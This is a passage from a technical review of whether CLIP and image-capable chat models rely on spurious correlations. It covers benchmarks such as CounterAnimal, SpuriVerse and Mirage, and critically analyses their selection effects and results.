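Each training step uses a batch of web images with their captions. It raises each image's score with its own caption relative to its scores with the other captions in the batch. To classify a photograph zero-shot, a user writes one sentence per label, such as "A photo of a flamingo", and picks the label whose sentence scores highest with the photograph.

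Like ordinary training, this objective rewards any feature that helps, including water if most flamingo pictures contain it. But a large web collection also contains flamingos in zoos and on lawns, and captions often mention things that a class label leaves out. Experiments were therefore needed to determine whether CLIP would learn fewer shortcuts than earlier models.

### Effective robustness and the belief of 2021 to 2023

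The first evidence came from ImageNet variants, test sets that share ImageNet's labels but contain different kinds of pictures, such as sketches, artistic renditions or objects in odd positions. Models trained on ImageNet did badly on them, and CLIP did much better. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how these gains seemed to suggest that CLIP had solved the problem of distribution shift, and how they set off a debate about what caused them.

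Higher accuracy on a variant does not by itself show robustness, because a model that is better on ordinary pictures is usually better on sketches too. Researchers therefore use a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from the ordinary test

The expected accuracy comes from a trend line fitted to many baseline models. Suppose models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically reach 50% on sketches. A new model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 60% on sketches then has an effective robustness of 10 points. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) fits such lines after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the relationship closer to linear.

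CLIP's effective robustness on the ImageNet variants was real, but it depended on the choice of test. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers designed most of these sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. CLIP's web data may also include pictures from the variants or similar ones, in which case the variants aren't a distribution shift for CLIP. A fair test would have to be based on correlations in CLIP's own training data.

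### CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues built such a test, CounterAnimal. They took a set of animal names from ImageNet and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share pictures of wildlife. They removed unclear pictures by hand and labelled the background of the rest as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass, water or sky. Then they ran a single CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. CounterAnimal has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

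The model used for this selection, ViT-B/32, was trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs. (In these names, ViT stands for vision transformer, the letter gives the network's size, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches it cuts the image into.) The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

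The table gives average accuracies for ten of the models that Wang and colleagues tested. Each model had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. LAION-2B is a larger LAION collection of about two billion pairs, and DataComp-1B is a strictly filtered collection of about one billion. The last column is the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones, calculated from their figures.

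| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 1.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
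| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Every CLIP model lost accuracy on the hard group. Larger models generally lost fewer points, but among those trained on LAION-2B, ViT-G/14 lost 13.5 points and the smaller ViT-H/14 lost 12.6. Cleaner data also helped. ViT-L/14 lost 9.4 points when trained on DataComp-1B and 16.0 when trained on LAION-2B, which is about twice the size of DataComp-1B. More data of the same kind made little difference. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14.

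Wang and colleagues also prove that contrastive training can produce a shortcut. Their simplified CLIP has linear encoders, one core feature of average size 1 and one spurious feature of size m, which agrees with the label almost always in training. Write σ and τ for the noise (the standard deviation) in the core and spurious features. Where the spurious feature points to the wrong label, the error rate in a large dataset is at least 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

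κ = (σ² + 2 − 2m) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2m − 1)²τ²)

With m = 2, σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, κ is −0.4. The model then gets at least 66% of cases wrong when the spurious feature disagrees with the label, which is worse than guessing between the two labels. When the feature agrees with the label, the model is at least 98% accurate. The proof requires a large spurious feature, few exceptions to the correlation, and more input dimensions than examples. These conditions are similar to those under which Puli and colleagues found shortcuts in ordinary classifiers.

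An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the theorem. They took pictures of nine kinds of object and gave each kind its own background colour in 80% of the training images. They trained CLIP further on these pictures, either with its contrastive objective or as an ordinary classifier, and tested it with the colours changed. The contrastive objective gave no meaningful advantage, even when the captions named the background colour. Any extra robustness in CLIP therefore probably comes from its pretraining data rather than from how it matches images to text.

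### How selection affects the comparison

ImageNet models did better than CLIP models on CounterAnimal's hard group when their accuracy on the easy group was similar. For example, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 85.4% on the easy group and 70.3% on the hard group, compared with 85.0% and 75.0% for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. In terms of effective robustness, CLIP was previously clearly above the trend line but is slightly below it here.

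That reversal is partly due to how Wang and colleagues chose the groups. The hard photographs are those on which a CLIP model did worst, so other CLIP models with similar training data will tend to fail on them too, while ImageNet models have somewhat different weaknesses. Choosing the groups with ResNet-50 would probably have produced larger drops for ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues say they meant the selection to favour CLIP's failures, and they leave ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M out of their analysis of scale for this reason. They are right that ImageNet models are more robust to the correlations in CounterAnimal, but this doesn't show that ImageNet models are more robust in general. CLIP's strong results on the ImageNet variants are also limited evidence of general robustness.

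Selection also inflates the size of the drop. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% on each of three backgrounds, with 130 photographs of each. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points between the best and worst backgrounds, which is over the 5-point threshold. Chance alone can't explain a drop of 30 points, but part of that drop may come from photographs that happen to be difficult for reasons other than the background, and those photographs would be difficult for other models too.

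Tu and colleagues offer a comparison without this problem, because their test pictures were not chosen for CLIP's failures. They used ImageNet-X, which labels ordinary ImageNet test pictures by what is unusual about them, to test 84 CLIP models and 127 models without language-image training. CLIP models had higher effective robustness on six of the ten factors tested, including unusual size, colour and texture, and lower effective robustness on unusual poses and partly visible objects. On unusual backgrounds they followed the same trend as the other models. Web-scale training therefore seems to have brought gains on several kinds of shift but no special protection against unusual backgrounds.

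### How much of the gap comes from backgrounds?

Something other than the background could have caused the lower score on the hard group. The flamingos in the easy group stand in water. Those in the hard group are in the sky, so many are presumably flying and have a different outline. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) argue in *Concept Regions Matter* that such differences explain most of the drop.

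Their evidence comes from an attribution method called Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI). It groups the patches of an image by how similar the model's internal representations of them are, so one cluster might cover a bird and another the lake. It then blocks the model's attention to one cluster at a time and gives each cluster more weight the further the score for a label falls. Agarwal and colleagues compare the resulting heatmap with an automatically drawn outline of the objects and call an error background-driven if the heatmap mostly covers the background. For the remaining errors, they use the language model GPT-4o to judge whether the wrong label looks similar to the right one, as with a jaguar and a cheetah.

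On CounterAnimal, their CLIP ViT-B/16 got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong. They attribute 6.23% and 7.26% respectively to the background. These two figures must be shares of the errors rather than of all photographs, because the same breakdown attributes 60.4% to confusion between similar animals, which is more than either error rate.

| | Easy | Hard | Difference |
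|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs the model got wrong | 32.1% | 46.6% | 14.5 points |
| Share of those errors attributed to the background | 6.23% | 7.26% | |
| Background-driven errors as a share of all photographs | 2.0% | 3.4% | 1.4 points |

Background-driven errors would then explain about a tenth of the gap. (The error rates match none of the five CLIP ViT-B/16 models that Wang and colleagues tested, so the two teams' set-ups probably differed in some way.)

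A tenth is probably too low. A snowy background can help the model recognise a polar bear, which raises the score on the easy group without producing any errors for CCI to classify. The background may also lead the model to choose the wrong one of two similar animals while most of the heatmap still covers the animal, and CCI would count that error as a confusion between similar animals. Agarwal and colleagues also include distracting objects such as buckets in the foreground outline, so a shortcut based on an object that often appears with the animal counts as foreground.

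Removing the background is a more direct test. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model to cut each picture into objects, then replaced everything outside the chosen object with grey and cropped the picture around that object. If backgrounds caused the whole gap between the easy and hard groups, this should have eliminated it. The gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5 for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, but stayed at roughly 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B and roughly 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on another filtered collection.

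The main procedure uses the true label to choose an object, picking the one for which the model gives that label the highest probability. Using the label makes little difference, since a version that chooses the object without it left almost the same gap, 8.8 points. Cropping is a bigger concern because it also enlarges the animal, which may account for some of the improvement.

The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that backgrounds explain a substantial minority of the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and little of it for the two models trained on filtered data, which fits the smaller drops that Wang and colleagues found after filtering. To a large extent, CounterAnimal's hard photographs are harder for reasons other than their backgrounds.

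CLIP still appears to rely on backgrounds. On Waterbirds, the same ViT-L/14 had a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 83.6%, far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured after ordinary training, though the comparison favors CLIP because it never trained on Waterbirds. When Rubinstein and colleagues greyed out the backgrounds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose to 96.0%. The birds in Waterbirds are cut-outs pasted onto backgrounds, so odd poses are not concentrated in the group with mismatched backgrounds. This makes the 12-point difference better evidence of reliance on backgrounds.

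### Changing the background with an image editor

Agarwal and colleagues also built a test, COVAR (Controlled Variants), to vary one factor at a time. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place each object in 20 settings, including a beach, a living room, a railway track and a crowded market. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on these 33,000 pictures than on the originals. Its accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

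A drop of this size would be strong evidence of reliance on backgrounds if the images in each pair differed only in background. But the editor is a generative model, and it may have altered the subject's outline, texture or lighting despite the instruction to keep the subject intact. Even unaltered, the lighting on the subject may not fit the new scene, and some combinations, such as a suspension bridge in a living room, are hard to imagine in a real photograph. A useful control would be to have the editor redraw a typical background. If accuracy also fell on those images, the editing itself would be part of the cause.

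The team's own attribution results leave the same doubt. CCI classifies 15.6% of the errors on the edited pictures as background-driven. The model got 47.8% of those pictures wrong, so the background-driven errors amount to 7.5% of the edited pictures, less than a third of the 23.8-point drop. The rest of the drop probably comes partly from background effects that CCI misses and partly from damage the editor did to the objects, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

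Another COVAR result depends less on this question. When the team shrank the object within a larger generated scene, the share of the same model's errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much, but the share was only 16.8%. Both changes involve generated images, so a general loss of image quality is unlikely to explain the difference. The result also agrees with what Hermann and colleagues found in smaller networks, which relied more on the background when the bird took up less of the picture.

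### Shortcuts that nobody thought to label

CounterAnimal and COVAR's background test start from a feature people already suspected. Other methods look for reliance on features no one has named in advance.

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) examined CLIP's internal representation of an image. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites this representation as a combination of components, with only a few of the 30,000 active at once. Many of the components respond to a recognisable pattern. To estimate how much a component contributed to a score, they multiplied its activity by the rate at which the score changes with that activity, which approximates the effect of switching the component off. They then looked for components that contributed a lot but did not match any expected label.

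This turned up hundreds of surprising components in both smaller and larger CLIP models. Some reflected written text in the images or peculiarities of the dataset. Others came from language, such as words with two meanings or compound names that contain the name of something else, like "cabbage butterfly". These are still unreliable links between a feature and the right answer, but background tests would not find them.

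Dreyer and colleagues found that zero-shot classification with text was more robust to the correlations in a particular dataset than a classifier trained on CLIP's image representations. In a test on skin lesions, a classifier trained this way relied on background features. A developer who adapts CLIP to a small medical dataset can therefore reintroduce the reliance on spurious correlations that broad pretraining was supposed to avoid.

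Some shortcuts are invisible to a person looking at the picture. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) follow up earlier evidence that vision encoders encode how a photograph was made, including the camera's manufacturer and the strength of the file compression. A linear classifier can predict such details from the encoder's output with accuracy well above chance. They attribute this to correlations between a photograph's subject and the camera and settings used to take it. In a web collection related to LAION, for example, pictures with football captions tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

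They tested this by controlling the correlation during training. In one experiment, they defined 22 compression settings, assigned one to each ImageNet class, and applied it to a chosen share of that class's images. As that share rose, the trained network's output revealed the compression setting more accurately and also revealed more about the camera. When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on images with the same link between class and compression, because the network had learned to use compression differences that people hardly notice as a shortcut.

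In a second experiment, Stojnić and colleagues used CLIP's contrastive objective to train encoders on three sets of 6.4 million web images. They left the natural correlation between subject and camera settings unchanged in one set, strengthened it in another and weakened it in the third. They then measured how much an encoder's ability to match pictures of the same subject depended on whether the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. This dependence was greatest after training on the strengthened set and tended to be smallest after training on the weakened one. The networks and datasets are much smaller than those of the largest CLIP models, so the experiments are better evidence for the cause of the effect than for its size at full scale. The natural correlations are also much weaker than the strongest artificial ones.

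A third approach needs no access to the model's internals. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) searches for unexpected associations in image retrieval, where a model ranks pictures by how well they match a query. A captioning model describes every picture in a collection, and a language model extracts the things each caption mentions. The method then compares how often each thing occurs in the highest-ranked pictures and in the whole collection. If 40% of all the faces are smiling but 70% of the top results for "person" are, the retrieval model associates "person" with smiling.

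The captions contain errors, but Parent and colleagues show that these need not reverse the result. If the captioning model mentions a smile in a share α of the smiling faces and a share β of the others, then on average

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the true difference of 30 points appears as 15, which is too small but has the right sign. The derivation assumes that both rates are the same among the top results as in the whole collection. This assumption could fail if, for example, close-ups rank higher and the captioning model detects smiles more easily in them. The method would then show an association with smiling that doesn't exist.

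In a collection of face photographs, the model AIMV2 over-represented Asian women by 18.7 points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling people by 12.3 for the query "person". Across the models tested, 14 of 15 associations held in the same direction in a second collection of faces, so most of them probably come from the models and not just from one dataset. The features the method found also distinguished top-ranked pictures from the others with an average score of 0.93 over four datasets (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Someone still has to judge which associations are spurious for a given use.

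### What scale improved

On CounterAnimal, accuracy on hard photographs rose from 37% with the smallest CLIP model in the table to 77% with the largest. This is a large practical gain, whatever its cause. But accuracy on easy photographs also rose, and both the smallest and largest models were 1.9 times as likely to be wrong on a hard photograph as on an easy one. The percentage-point gap between easy and hard photographs shrinks partly because larger models make fewer mistakes overall.

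Whether this counts as greater robustness depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions about size and data quality also hold for effective robustness, which adjusts for overall accuracy differently. In Agarwal and colleagues' results, however, size makes little difference. Among models trained on LAION-2B, background-driven errors affected 6.8% of the edited pictures for ViT-L/14, 6.5% for ViT-H/14 and 6.8% for ViT-bigG/14. These figures are each model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that were background-driven.

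The evidence is more consistent that increasing the amount of data is not enough. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs followed the same trend on each visual factor, so adding data moved models along that trend without changing it. The source of the data did matter, because models trained on OpenAI's collection followed a different trend and were more robust to unusual backgrounds.

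Filtering the data looks more promising, though the evidence is not settled. Models trained on filtered data had smaller drops on CounterAnimal, and Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that curated data reduce reliance on backgrounds. Their own table is less clear. With ViT-B/32, background-driven errors made up 23.6% of all errors on the edited pictures after training on the filtered DataComp-1B, compared with 14.0% after training on OpenAI's collection. Filtering also changes many properties of a dataset at once, and none of these studies isolates the one that helps.

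The encoders in these comparisons date from 2021 to 2025, and many chat models that accept images use an encoder of this kind as their first stage. A language model that can reason about the picture might correct some of the encoder's mistakes, but it can't recover details that the encoder didn't pass on.

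## Do models that answer questions about images still use shortcuts?

Chat models that accept images still use shortcuts, at least through the latest generation researchers have tested. Because they process text as well as images, they have cues that an image classifier lacks. A model can say how many legs a chicken in a picture has by counting them or by recalling that chickens have two. The wording of a multiple-choice question can also hint at the answer. The older problem of objects that usually appear together also remains.

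The newest models in the tests below are GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from February 2026. The tests do not cover the stronger models released later in 2026.

### SpuriVerse

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts by starting with a model's mistakes. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks, then narrowed down its wrong answers.

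| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o answers wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o, shown the error, attributes it to a spurious correlation and names a likely feature | 1,717 |
| Human reviewers agree, correcting the named feature where necessary | 194 |
| On synthetic images, accuracy is at least 30 points lower with the feature than without it | 124 |

In the last step, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same right answer, only one of which included the spurious feature. For a question about the weather with the answer "sunny", for example, one description might add a person holding an umbrella. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made ten pictures from each description. The team tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max on both sets and kept the pattern if at least one model showed the 30-point gap. SpuriVerse has 124 patterns, each with one real question and ten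 synthetic ones that contain the feature, for a total of 1,364 questions. In about a third of the patterns, the model relies on objects that often appear together, as when it says that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. In slightly more, it answers about the most prominent thing in the scene instead of the thing in the question.

The table compares eight of the 15 models tested. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same four benchmarks.

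| Model | Real questions | Synthetic questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
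| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model reached the chance level on the real questions, and the best score was 37.9%. This is partly because Yang and colleagues used only questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong, so its score had to be low. As on CounterAnimal, this selection also lowers the scores of models that share its weaknesses. Ambiguous questions and questions with a wrong answer key are also overrepresented among a strong model's errors, and the human reviewers may have missed some. Shared errors may explain why o3, which like GPT-4o comes from OpenAI, did worse here than Llama-3.2-11B despite doing far better on ordinary questions.

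The 30-point threshold lowers the synthetic scores in the same way. If a model is right 60% of the time with or without a feature, and each set has ten pictures, chance produces a gap of at least 30 points in the expected direction about 13% of the time. If the three models varied independently, at least one would show such a gap in a third of cases. Of the 194 candidates, 64% passed, so most of the 124 patterns are probably real, but some may not be. The pictures that passed will also tend to be unusually difficult.

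The synthetic questions are still informative, because their pictures are new and a flaw in the original photograph can't explain the errors. Models that weren't used to choose the patterns, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also did badly on them. Pictures with and without the feature are compared on the same question with the same right answer. This is close to a counterfactual pair, but Stable Diffusion generated each picture separately, so other details will differ. The 35-point gap between o3's synthetic and ordinary scores is weaker evidence, because it compares different questions.

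### Missed and hallucinated objects

A model that relies on an object's usual surroundings may miss the object when they are absent, or report it when only the surroundings are present, an error called object hallucination. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measures both errors. For each object, GPT-4 proposes up to 32 cues, which are things that often appear near it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly each cue appears, and the model under test answers yes-or-no questions about whether the object is present in the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs.

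recognition gap = P("yes" | object and cue) − P("yes" | object, no cue)

hallucination gap = P("yes" | cue, no object) − P("yes" | neither)

For each object, Hosseini and colleagues report the cue with the largest gap. The table gives averages over the objects in COCO, a collection of photos of everyday scenes.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
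|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

All the figures are shares of "yes" answers. They are not a ranking of the models, because the strongest cue can differ between models.

Reporting only the largest gap inflates it. If a model recognises an object 90% of the time whatever the surroundings, its recognition rates on two sets of 100 photographs will typically differ by about 4 points by chance, and the largest of 30 independent differences would average about 9. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and report that the effects are statistically significant, but the true recognition gaps are probably smaller than those in the table. The hallucination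 gaps are harder to attribute to chance. If the true hallucination rate were 2% whatever the surroundings, the largest of 30 independent differences would average about 4 points, while the gaps in the table range from 6.5 to 19.

A photograph of a hydrant in a warehouse may also be difficult for other reasons, such as poor light. Editing the photograph avoids some of these problems. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) took questions from POPE, a common test of object hallucination, for which the right answer was "yes", and then hid or replaced the object. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" for 96% of the original pictures. It still did so for 90% when the exact shape of the object was blacked out, and for 74% when a rectangle around it was blacked out. The 90% figure overstates the problem, because a black patch shaped like a dog still shows the outline of a dog.

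Replacing the object with an unrelated one removes the outline as well. The correct answer is then always "no", but six open models answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time, with Qwen3-VL-32B at 35%. Gemini 3 made these replacements, and some errors may come from imperfect edits. Without any image, the models' accuracy on the benchmark fell to near chance, so many of these answers must have relied on the rest of the scene.

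Some of this reliance arises before the language model is involved. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder and found an average recognition gap of about 6 points, similar to the gap for the full Qwen2-VL model on the same dataset. This is consistent with CLIP's reliance on backgrounds, described earlier.

### When a familiar object changes

The language model introduces a different shortcut: recognising an object and then reporting what is usually true of it. Here the spurious feature is the object's identity, and the core feature is the detail the question is about.

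Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this with altered images of well-known things. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals and change the logos on cars and shoes, and they wrote programs to draw altered flags and game boards. After checking the generated pictures by hand, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

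| Subject | Alteration | Mean accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
| Logos | A changed graphic element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
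| Optical illusions | Half of them changed so that the usual answer is wrong | 50.9% |

Accuracy averaged 17.05% across the seven subjects, and 75.70% of the answers would have been right for the normal object. Accuracy on the illusion questions was 50.9%, which is chance level because each question had only two possible answers. On the altered illusions alone, it was 23.7%. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so the models could not have learned the right pattern from training. Over half of the models' wrong answers about the odd cell followed the pattern of the cells around it.

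All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures. This shows that they recognised the subjects, but not that they could count, because prior knowledge that dogs have four legs is enough to answer correctly. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the altered pictures, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of answers matching the normal object fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. Nearly half of the answers that no longer followed prior knowledge were therefore still wrong, which suggests that the models are also poor at counting. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so the images were not trivial for them either.

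A simple classifier trained on the output of vision encoders could tell the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. For this task, the failure therefore seems to occur in the language model, which receives the information but doesn't use it.

Vo and colleagues report similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok-4. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, also tested GPT-5, using pairs of original and altered pictures, including fashion items, brain scans and objects to count. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. These drops may be larger than in normal use, because the prompts stated what is usually true before asking what the picture showed.

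Nearly every dog in everyday photographs has four legs, so a model that assumes this will rarely be wrong. The shortcut matters when people use a model to find exceptions, such as product defects or counterfeit logos.

### Answering without the image

Withholding the image is a simple way to test whether the text contains hints to the answer. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness*, using medical questions from the journals NEJM and JAMA, each pairing a short case description with one or more images. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones. These results don't establish that GPT-5 used a shortcut, because the symptoms in a case description can be enough for a diagnosis, and a doctor would be right to use them.

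A better test uses questions that require the image. Clinicians agreed that 175 questions in the NEJM set do, and many of these have little more text than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% on them with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it often refused to answer. Refusing is arguably the right response, but refusals count as failures on the benchmark.

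Gu and colleagues then looked for the source of the extra 18 points. Changing the order of the options lowered GPT-5's score without the image to 32.0%, ten fewer correct answers. Replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions lowered it to 20%, which is chance. GPT-5 was probably using the relations among the original options, or had seen the complete list before and recognised it. The drop to chance would be surprising if GPT-5 had only memorised the right answers, because the right answer was still in the list. With the image present, the same replacement raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options are easy to reject.

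They also replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a different option, which changed the right answer but not the text. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% with the original images to 51.7% with the new ones, though the new images may also have been harder to read.

A later study covers more models and more subjects. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images and without mentioning that they were missing. They define the mirage score as

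mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%, but guessing also earns a score on this measure. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model with 80% accuracy on it would have a mirage score of 63% if it flipped a coin whenever the image was missing. The last column below subtracts the guessing rate from both accuracies before dividing, using the figures for GPT-5.1.

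| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Guessing | Mirage score | Score above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% | 63% | 45% |

About half of GPT-5.1's accuracy above chance on these benchmarks therefore doesn't require the image. Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them in every case, but by their own counts this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, which scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

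The team also trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading image models and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The wording of the questions must contain strong hints, but this result doesn't show that the larger models use those hints when they are given the X-ray.

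Every test that withholds the image has the same gap. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that an answer alone doesn't show whether a model used the image it was given, so researchers have to infer this by comparing answers with and without the image. But a model that guesses well without the image might still use it when it's available.

Accuracy without images also depends heavily on the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new questions designed to depend on the image. Without the images, the accuracy of six open models fell to between 1% and 9%. High accuracy without images is therefore partly due to the use of older public benchmarks, whose questions may also have been in the models' training data.

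It is hard to remove only the compromised questions from a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models got right without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. As with SpuriVerse, the selection causes some of this drop. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions, so the procedure also discards many sound questions, while keeping those where the text points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues advise against reading the new scores as absolute measures.

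A missing image can also cause problems outside benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about pictures that did not exist, and on average the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time. When the prompt stated that there was one attachment, Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed serious conditions, including melanoma and heart attacks, although no image was attached. An image that fails to upload could therefore lead to a false diagnosis instead of an error message.

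### Prompts, tools and fine-tuning

Since these models follow instructions, the easiest remedy is to warn them. Yang and colleagues tried two prompts on SpuriVerse. In the first, they asked the model to reason step by step. In the second, they warned it that the image might contain spurious features and asked it to describe them before answering without relying on them. The table shows accuracy on the real questions.

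| Model | Plain question | Step-by-step reasoning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 25.0% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 35.5% | 33.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9% | 37.9% | 51.6% |

Reasoning helped only GPT-4o, and part of that gain may be an artefact of how the questions were selected. GPT-4o got all of them wrong under a particular prompt, so almost any change of prompt will correct some of its answers. This also inflates its gain from the warning. The questions were not selected for the other two models' errors, so their gains of about 14 points are a better estimate of the warning's effect. The warning lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary questions by only about 2 points, but the best result with it was just 11 points above chance.

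Hosseini and colleagues had less success with similar instructions. Telling Qwen2-VL to focus on key details and avoid misleading background cues raised its hallucination rate on images containing the cue from 9.5% to 16.4%. Naming the strongest cue lowered the rate to 4.8%, but recognition of real objects in unusual surroundings also fell, from 91.9% to 88.9%. Naming the cue seems to have made the model less likely to say "yes", whether or not the object was there.

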